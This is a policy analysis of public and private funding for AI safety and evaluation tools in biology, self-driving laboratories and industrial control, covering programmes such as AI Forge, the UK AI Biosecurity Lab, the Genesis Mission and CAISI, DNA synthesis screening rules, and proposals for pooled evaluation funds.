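The May thesis still lists the main demonstrations as goals for the remaining year and a half. By default, the tools should be open source or have similarly permissive licences, so an equipment maker anywhere could use them for free. Teams working on applications may keep some of their work private so that they can sell it.

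### Who will maintain the tools after 2027?

Ammann lists this as an open question. Somebody will have to fix bugs, write documentation, agree on standards and decide which changes to accept, but the thesis doesn't name an organisation or a budget for this work.

Four engineers to maintain the tools, at £150,000 each, would cost £600,000 a year, or about 1% of what the whole programme cost. But free tools are a public good, so every company that uses them can wait for another to pay. The uncertainty alone could put off plant owners, because a plant may run the same controller for decades and it would be risky to rely on proof software that nobody has promised to maintain.

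Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the tools for training new models, because incorrect work is much harder to get past a proof checker than past an ordinary software test. That may give them a reason to help maintain the proof checker, but not necessarily the parts of the toolkit that describe pumps and pipes.

### AI Forge

AI Forge, an American programme, will pay university teams to work on fifteen research problems that its sponsors think companies neglect. DARPA's request for information described projects costing $750,000 to $3m or more and lasting up to a year, with several awards a year. The first round is limited to $1.5m per project, including the university's overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, GovSignals' website for the programme's online forum.

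A grant may be worth more than the limit, because the limit excludes computing. Slides by the programme's manager in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) show AI companies contributing computing power and model credits, apparently in return for early software and access to new talent.

DARPA had not listed any awards by late October 2026, and it doesn't seem to have announced any since. It received nearly 130 responses from universities, so lack of interest isn't the problem. The programme is also young, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it with DARPA, planned to launch the forum only in summer 2026.

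Each university can submit one proposal per round, on one of the fifteen problems. If the first round produced five awards on five different problems chosen at random, the chance that one was about evaluating AI for scientific discovery would be one in three. The real chance is probably lower, because the sponsors are looking for work that helps national security and several of the other problems have a more obvious military use.

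Some of those other problems also matter to laboratories and plants. One is how to compare the behaviour of two versions of a model. A plant owner could use such a comparison to decide whether an update has invalidated the old safety record. Another is how to trace a failure back through many actions without seeing inside the model, which would help a laboratory whose synthesis failed at step 400 because of a mistake at step 12. DARPA's report also suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions. That could make constant checking practical in a self-driving laboratory, where most actions are routine.

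The programme expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so anyone should be able to use them. But only American universities and military academies can do the research. The rules exclude the US national laboratories, even as partners, although some of them have the secure facilities and specialist knowledge needed for tests involving dangerous biology or power grids. A one-year project also gives teams enough time to build a test, but not to collect a useful record of rare failures.

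### Britain's biosecurity package

The British government announced more than £600m for AI security and related work in October 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that £165m of it is for biosecurity and £120m is for the AI Security Institute. The biosecurity money consists of £100m for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65m for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and vaccines against priority pathogens.

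The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will work with health agencies, defence scientists, universities and companies. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

Those tasks could save many lives, but they don't involve testing AI models. A system that detects an unfamiliar virus in sewage is useful whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an attacker with a protein model. It is a good last line of defence, especially against misuse of models that people have already downloaded. But a university can't use it to check whether its new protein model is safe to release, and it only helps once the virus is spreading.

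The lab could take on model testing later. Its mission includes understanding biological threats, and the Cabinet Office says its research will cover risks that advances in AI make possible. The British company Basecamp Research will give it access to biological AI models, and Google DeepMind hopes to provide its own specialised science models. The lab may therefore have the models, biologists and computing power needed to test biological models well. But it would be testing products from companies that support it.

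OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200m between them, none of it in cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100m in credits, access and technical support.

This help is valuable because companies' filters would otherwise block some of the lab's work. But the lab can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer, and £100m of credits may cost a company much less than £100m to supply. Describing the lab's budget as £300m would therefore be misleading. The government's £100m is also hard to judge, because the government didn't say in the announcement how many years the money has to last. It would come to £20m a year over five years, or £10m a year over ten. The government also hadn't named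 a director, a site or a starting date.

The £120m for the AI Security Institute is more likely to pay for tests of models. The institute's staff have already worked on Fable's safeguards and on data filtering for protein models. But they also work on chatbots, cyber attacks and other subjects, and Ingham gives no figure for biology. If a tenth went to biological models, it would pay for two tools at £6m each, the price used in the earlier examples.

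For industry, the package includes £70m for a centre that will use AI to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60m for a national cyber defence system. Like ARIA's firewall, both protect plants from attackers but not from their own controllers. The government's Sovereign AI Fund will also start investing in physical and industrial AI, such as robots and autonomous machines. These investments may increase demand for safety evidence, but they don't fund its production.

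### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the American government's main programme for using AI in science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research awards, data and facilities. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the executive order that launched the programme in November 2025 couldn't create new funding by itself. The group also saw the programme as a chance for the government to build up its oversight of AI in fields such as biotechnology.

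The awards so far are mostly for discovery. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (October 2026) announced 12 projects worth $159m. The average of about $13m each is nearly nine times the limit for a first-round AI Forge project. At least nine of the 12 aim to make discoveries or improve equipment, and none of those nine has a safety tool as its main product.

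Some of the funded projects may still produce useful parts of a safety or evaluation tool. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for instance, will build a digital twin of its experimental fusion device to simulate and improve how it runs. Engineers could use the same simulation to see what a bad command would do. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on software that runs particle accelerators automatically, and the project will need some way to keep the accelerators within safe limits. If the team published its method, builders of other automatic equipment could learn from it.

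Other projects increase the amount of testing needed. The University of Washington is building AI tools to predict and design enzymes. Most uses of such tools are harmless, but developers rarely test biological models of this kind for dangerous abilities. The department's short description of the project doesn't mention such a test, although the team could still run one.

The largest sum for laboratories comes from NSF, which has committed $380m to 20 self-driving laboratory sites with the Astera Institute, a research non-profit, according to the trade publication GovCon Wire. Each site will presumably spend part of its $19m on protecting its own equipment and staff, but has little reason to build tests for the others.

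NSF could deal with that when it sets the grant terms. Setting aside 1% of the money would provide $3.8m for a shared collection of faulty commands. NSF could also require every site to record failures and near misses in the same format. Twenty sites could together reach the 300,000 failure-free operations in the earlier calculation if each completed 15,000, or about 41 a day for a year. The combined record would be less informative if the sites did very different experiments, but it would still provide far more evidence than a single laboratory could collect.

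The US defence department planned to contribute more than $200m in the financial year that ended in September 2026, and over $1.3bn the following year. Its main project is a "Digital Biosecurity Forge" with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The project could include tests of biological models, but its name alone is not enough to count it as funding for safety tools.

### America's testing centre

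CAISI, the American centre that tested Fable's safeguards, has a far smaller budget than the Genesis Mission. U.S. House members (2026) wrote in a letter to colleagues that Congress had provided $55m for AI research and measurement at NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, including $10m for CAISI. The $10m is a ceiling, because the text accompanying the law, as quoted by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, reads "up to" $10m. NIST's own figure for the year is $11m. The Genesis Mission's $5bn is about 450 times that, although some of it will cover several years.

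The government has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28m in 2027. According to slides from NIST (2026), the extra money is meant to speed up innovation and help American AI dominate world markets, so it may not pay for more safety tests. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9m to $729.2m, a cut almost seven times as large as CAISI's increase. NIST says it would protect its work on AI, biotechnology and measurement.

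A U.S. Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would establish CAISI in law and give it a broader role. It would also require NIST and the Department of Energy to set up a programme of testbeds (facilities for careful, repeatable tests). The programme would prioritise finding security weaknesses, including those related to biological and chemical threats and critical infrastructure. It could use the national laboratories, which AI Forge leaves out, and work with companies of any size.

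The bill would come closer to covering biology and industry together than any existing American programme. But participation would be voluntary, and the bill focuses more on threats than on accidents. The centre would keep information that companies gave in confidence private, but could publish combined results that didn't identify anyone. Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to fund the testbeds.

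The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* would instead have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions for research on understanding what happens inside AI models and making them harder to attack. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in December 2025, and it went to a committee.

A government that offers a prize pays only for results. But competitors have to pay for their research first, which is easier for an AI company than for a university group with no income from its model. A prize also needs a clear way to pick the winner. For a defence against attacks, judges might do this by trying to break it. Judging a danger test for protein models would be much harder, because nobody yet knows which scores mean danger.

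### Europe's test sites

The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities let companies try out AI and robots in realistic conditions before selling them. The EU and its member countries are sharing the cost of more than €220m over five years from 2023. The facilities are organised into four networks of sites, for manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and cities.

The manufacturing sites could help small companies, few of which have a spare production line on which to test a controller. But a few weeks on a test site can't prove that dangerous failures are rare, and testing one company's product doesn't necessarily produce a tool that others can use. The facilities would do more for safety if they also published collections of faults that any company could use to test its own equipment.

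### Which gaps have money?

The table sets the main gaps in biology, laboratories and industry against the government programmes that come closest to filling them.

| Gap | Closest government money | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | |
| Danger tests for protein and genome models | AI Security Institute (£120m); CAISI (about $11m) | Some, but both have many other subjects to cover |
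| Tests of AI agents that use biological models | The same two bodies | Possibly some; neither has a known budget for it |
| **Laboratories** | | |
| Ways to check AI's scientific findings | AI Forge (up to $1.5m per first-round project) | No known award yet |
| Shared safety tests for self-driving laboratories | NSF's autonomous laboratories ($380m) | Pays for the laboratories, with no known share for common tests |
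| Trials that compare test scores with results at the bench | No dedicated programme | A private foundation is paying for one trial |
| Register of accidents and near misses | No dedicated programme | None |
| **Industry** | | |
| Software with computer-checked proofs | Safeguarded AI (£59m) | A lot, starting with cybersecurity |
| Realistic plant models and collections of faults | EU test sites (over €220m for four sectors); perhaps Safeguarded AI later | A little |
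| Shared records of failures in plants | No dedicated programme | None |

Verified software has the clearest funding, but it is also the tool AI companies have been most willing to build themselves. Safeguarded AI can still contribute by making its tools free and by working on systems that involve physical equipment, but only if it reaches those systems before its funding runs out.

The gaps with little or no funding mostly need slow work in the physical world, such as running experiments, measuring equipment or keeping records for years. This work fits badly into a one-year grant or an eight-week sprint, and computing credits pay for very little of it.

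Ordinary research grants outside any large programme may fill some of these gaps. For example, NSF helped pay for LabSafety Bench, and SecureBio has American and European government contracts. Grants like these can produce a good test, but a register of failures needs someone to run it after the grant ends, and companies have to trust that person enough to report their failures.

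## How else can the tools be paid for or required?

Instead of giving a grant, a government can get a safety tool built by requiring someone else to pay for it. Companies and philanthropists also pay for some tools voluntarily, and DNA screening shows how much voluntary funding can achieve without a law.

### Pooling companies' money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies set up an AI Assessment Fund before a disaster happens. Each company might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund, not the company, would choose and pay the outsiders who assess the company's models. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 business owners set up something similar, an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection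 bodies.

By their estimate, a leading company would owe $10m to $50m, close to what a large American company pays its auditors. The existing AI Safety Fund is much smaller than the proposed fund. It began in late 2023 and has over $10m from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A company with $20bn of capital spending would owe the proposed fund that much by itself.

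The AI Safety Fund made grants in November 2024 and December 2025, choosing the second group from over 100 proposals. The first round funded only research on versions of leading models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That excluded protein models from universities and unreleased models, which a company can still change before anyone is exposed to them. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*), so the fund seems to be running down.

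A pool can solve a coordination problem, and a fixed percentage would mean the companies don't have to negotiate their shares every year. But joining is voluntary, so a company could still refuse.

A voluntary pool can't fix an externality, so it probably wouldn't pay for a danger test of a university's protein model. A compulsory levy could pay for one, but it would be a tax, and somebody would have to decide how to spend the money.

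Equipment makers are better placed to copy the boiler owners. Each could test its own monitors on a shared collection of sensor faults, so ten makers could split the cost and each gain more than it paid.

### Keeping evaluators independent

Many organisations that test AI models are small and could have to lay off staff if they lost one large customer. Koivula and Tlaie compare them with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that ignored signs of fraud at the American energy company Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. An evaluator's staff may also own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or hope to work for the company they are testing. Studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives push auditors towards conclusions that managers like.

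Paying evaluators through a fund removes the most direct pressure on them, because a company can't cancel the contract of an evaluator who criticises it. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators to a different company after a set period, giving them a protected way to report interference, and penalising companies that retaliate. Rotation is harder in biology than in accounting because there are so few evaluators to rotate.

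The fund also has to be independent. If the companies choose its managers together, they may all prefer a lenient evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want an independent non-profit to run it. They cite the original arrangement of the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute managed. But that arrangement lasted less than two years. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own industry body has managed the AI Safety Fund since then.

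Funding evaluators independently of AI companies doesn't give them access to the companies' models. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study funded by philanthropists, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models. The closed models often refused the riskier questions and tasks involving viral proteins, or a filter blocked the requests. These safeguards are encouraging, but they prevented the researchers from measuring what those models could do if someone got past the safeguards.

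### How a company checks a DNA order

Synthesis screening checks both the sequence and the customer. Under the American government's 2024 rules, which it has since replaced, software looked for the closest match to each 200-letter stretch of the sequence, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It flagged an order if the closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin. Sequences that also occur in something unregulated were exempt, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.

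A reviewer may check the customer by looking up their publications and employer, searching sanctions lists and asking further questions. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it.

Checking a DNA sequence costs very little. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), says free tools can screen thousands of letters a second. Checking customers has cost more, but AI is making it cheaper. IFP cites a study in which a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI help, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. For a company with 10,000 customers, that would cut the bill from about $140,000 to about $12,000.

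### Who provides the free tools?

In May 2024, IBBIS, a Swiss non-profit, released the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source screening program that DNA companies can run on their own computers. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, gave IBBIS $3m to get started, according to Longterm Wiki. SecureDNA, another Swiss non-profit, offers free screening that uses cryptography to keep orders private (Longterm Wiki's *SecureDNA*). Its founders include the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

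Free screening software still needs an up-to-date definition of which sequences are dangerous. IBBIS hosts the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium to work on this. The consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences and makes test sets that show whether a screening program meets its standards. Over 30 organisations belong to it, including all the major makers of screening tools. Manifund's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, an appeal for donations, describes a paid staff of about four, one of them part-time, and more than 40 unpaid expert advisers.

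The consortium's members together pay just over $100,000 a year, and the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio has matched their fees. The consortium has enough money to last until the end of 2026. It is asking for $539,800 to have standards ready by the middle of 2027, or $305,500 to have them ready late that year. New American screening rules take full effect in October 2027, so the cheaper plan could finish after suppliers have to comply. The companies that use the standards haven't covered the difference of about $234,000, though it is tiny compared with the government programmes for AI in science.

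A Microsoft team found that AI-designed proteins exposed a weakness in screening, and companies and non-profits then worked to repair it (The Washington Times (2025)). Google DeepMind has since developed a trial version of a watermark, a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins that doesn't stop them working. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests that such marks could help DNA companies judge orders. The marks would help only if the model's developer had added them, and people who download an open model might be able to remove them.

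A philanthropist doesn't need a return, so donations can fix either a coordination failure or an externality. Donations can also pay for tests of a university's model without the university's money, as in RAND's study, which included two specialised protein models. The main limits are the size of the gifts and the small number of people doing the work. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on DNA screening and none working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

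In a field this small, it is also hard to keep funders and recipients separate. In November 2026 Sentinel Bio hired Tessa Alexanian, who had developed the Common Mechanism and helped to run the consortium, to lead its DNA programme. She knows the work extremely well, but she will now help to judge projects she built. Funders can also change their priorities. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio might give screening a lower priority if technical advances made it less effective. That would be a sensible use of donations, but DNA companies would have to find another way to maintain tools they had come to rely on.

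### How a rule creates customers

Free tools haven't persuaded enough DNA companies to screen their customers. IFP explains that a company bears the cost of screening, while nearly all the benefit goes to the public. If someone misused the company's DNA, investigators might never trace it back. A careful company can also lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't screen.

Mandatory screening deals with both problems by making every supplier pay, and it gives the makers of screening tools customers. IFP cites a British estimate that it would bring society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. The estimate depends heavily on how likely a man-made pandemic is, which nobody knows well, but the benefits could be far lower and still exceed the cost.

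Many of those who would have to comply want the rule. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed in June, asks Congress to make screening mandatory. Major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

American policy on screening DNA orders has changed too often for a supplier to plan around it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how screening went from voluntary advice in 2010 to a condition of federal funding in 2023, which a new president overturned in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House brought the condition back in a stronger form. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified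 suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified, check its customers and keep records for at least eight years.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can also count against their whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases. But laboratories that use only private money can buy from anyone.

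The effects can reach other countries. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from Johns Hopkins University, suggests that access to the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. It also warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. For example, established suppliers could push for paperwork that a new competitor couldn't afford.

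Certification could make screening a weaker deterrent. IFP argues that screening deters attackers partly because they can't tell which suppliers do it, and advises against publishing a list. But a university that wants to buy only from certified suppliers needs to know who they are. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely avoid this problem.

The policy also costs money that the White House hasn't set aside. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software, all "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy doubts NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time. Esvelt welcomes the policy but expects it to give universities' biosafety staff much more work.

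### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S.3741, would extend screening to all companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesisers to people in the United States, whoever the customer is. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January 2026. The Commerce Department would have to write the rules within a year and review them at least every two years.

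Suppliers would have to check both sequences and customers. They would also need a way to share information about suspicious orders while keeping customers' details private. Auditors would inspect suppliers and send test orders at random intervals to see whether the suppliers noticed them. Established universities could get faster service, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

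A court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000. That penalty alone might not persuade a large supplier to check its customers, because checking 50,000 of them at $14.04 each would cost almost as much, about $702,000. The incentive would be stronger with AI help, which would cut the cost of the same checks to about $59,000. A supplier would also have to consider that losing its approval would mean losing every customer with federal funding.

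NIST would develop standards, test the screening methods, and research models that predict what a sequence does. That research could matter because *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that analysts doubt whether comparing orders with known sequences will be enough as AI design improves. The bill would also create a setting where researchers could safely test new biosecurity tools.

The bill doesn't authorise any money for this work. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would authorise $5m a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, but it wouldn't require any company to screen. The $25m total would come out of the amount already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to provide it each year. The House passed the act in July (BillTrack50). Together the two bills would form a nearly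 complete policy, with suppliers paying for the checks and taxpayers paying for the standards.

S.3741 is still with the Senate Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th) Congressional Activities*). A related House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee at the end of August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants sponsors to combine the two and get the result passed early in the next Congress.

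### Conditions on what the government buys

A government can also refuse to buy products that haven't passed a test. One of the rival screening bills would make federal agencies buy DNA only from verified suppliers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. SecureBio likewise proposes requiring an independent test of the biological abilities of any AI model that the government buys or uses.

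The seller would pay for the test and probably recover some of the cost through its prices. Requiring the test gives the government a say over safety without a new regulator, but only over companies that want its business. If a company makes £2m a year in profit from government sales, it will accept a test that costs £1m a year but may stop selling to the government if the test costs £3m.

A purchasing condition could work well for a publicly owned water company, which could ask every bidder for evidence that its controller is safe. It works badly for a free protein model, because the university that released it would gain nothing by paying for a test. A government laboratory that wanted to use the model would have to pay for the required test itself or use another model.

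### Legal protection for developers who submit to testing

SecureBio also suggests protecting developers from some legal claims if they submit their models for testing and deal with the risks that testers find. This could persuade companies to accept tests they would otherwise refuse.

The £10bn firm in the earlier example has an expected loss of £10m a year from a possible £50bn accident. Suppose a test and the resulting repairs would cost £4m a year and cut the risk by 30%. The firm would refuse, because it would save only £3m a year. If taking the test protected it from all claims, it would save £10m a year and accept.

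But the protection could make the public less safe. Suppose the firm could also halve the risk by spending £1m a year on a monitor that the test doesn't cover. Without legal protection, it would buy the monitor to save £5m, and the total expected loss would fall from £50m to £25m a year. With protection, it would take the test but have no financial reason to buy the monitor, so the expected loss would be £35m. A safer law would keep firms liable for dangers that the test didn't cover, or that they knew about and ignored.

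Legal protection would do little for a university group that gives its model away. Victims would struggle to trace any harm to the model, so the group probably doesn't expect anyone to sue.

### Virginia's verification bodies

A 2026 Virginia law requires a state commission to study "independent verification organizations" but does not create them. Developers could volunteer to have these expert bodies check their AI systems against safety standards, and those that passed would receive a seal of approval.

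A seal would help most where buyers care about safety but can't judge it themselves. A plant owner choosing between two controllers might pay more for the one with a seal, which would give both suppliers a reason to apply for it. A seal would do less to prevent harm to outsiders, because customers may not pay extra to protect them.

Developers would presumably pay for the checks, which creates the same conflict of interest that Enron's auditor had. If a developer can choose who checks its system, a lenient body will attract more business than a strict one. The state could assign the bodies itself, or retest some approved systems and withdraw the licence of any body that had missed obvious faults.

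### Which method suits which problem?

| Method | Who pays | Who controls the work | What it can fix | Does it reach a university's open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Member companies | The fund's managers | Coordination failure | Only if members choose to test it |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors and non-profits | Either problem, on a small scale | Yes |
| DNA screening law | Suppliers, then their customers | Commerce Department and NIST | Externality | Not the model, but some of what people design with it |
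| Purchasing condition | Sellers, then taxpayers | The agency that buys | Externality, if the government is a big customer | Rarely |
| Legal protection | Developers, and victims who can no longer sue | Whoever sets the test | Externality, if firms stay liable for other dangers | Hardly |
| Verification body | Developers | The body and whoever licenses it | Buyers' lack of information | Only if the university volunteers |
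| Condition on research grants | The funder, or the research budget | The funder | Externality | Yes, if the funder pays for the research |

Grant conditions are the most direct way to reach universities. The government already uses one to control where scientists buy DNA, and could use another to require scientists to test a risky model before releasing it. If the test cost £50,000, the funder could add that to the grant. Without that money, the university would have to do less research, and might be tempted to describe its model as low-risk to avoid the test.

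The American government hasn't taken this step. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the new screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of biological AI models. A separate policy from July 2026 restricts high-risk biological research but doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including building models, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved.

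In August 2026, RAND published a roadmap that also addresses universities. It sets out nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons, with the work to be shared among governments, scientists, health services and technology companies. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that open-source tools and data, including those from universities, worry her more than drug companies' private ones. She wants to keep building large biological datasets to help cure diseases, but to let only legitimate scientists use the most dangerous parts.

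A government that pays for such a dataset can set those terms before anyone trains a model on it. The government then doesn't have to control the finished model, although the terms wouldn't bind a university that collects its own data.
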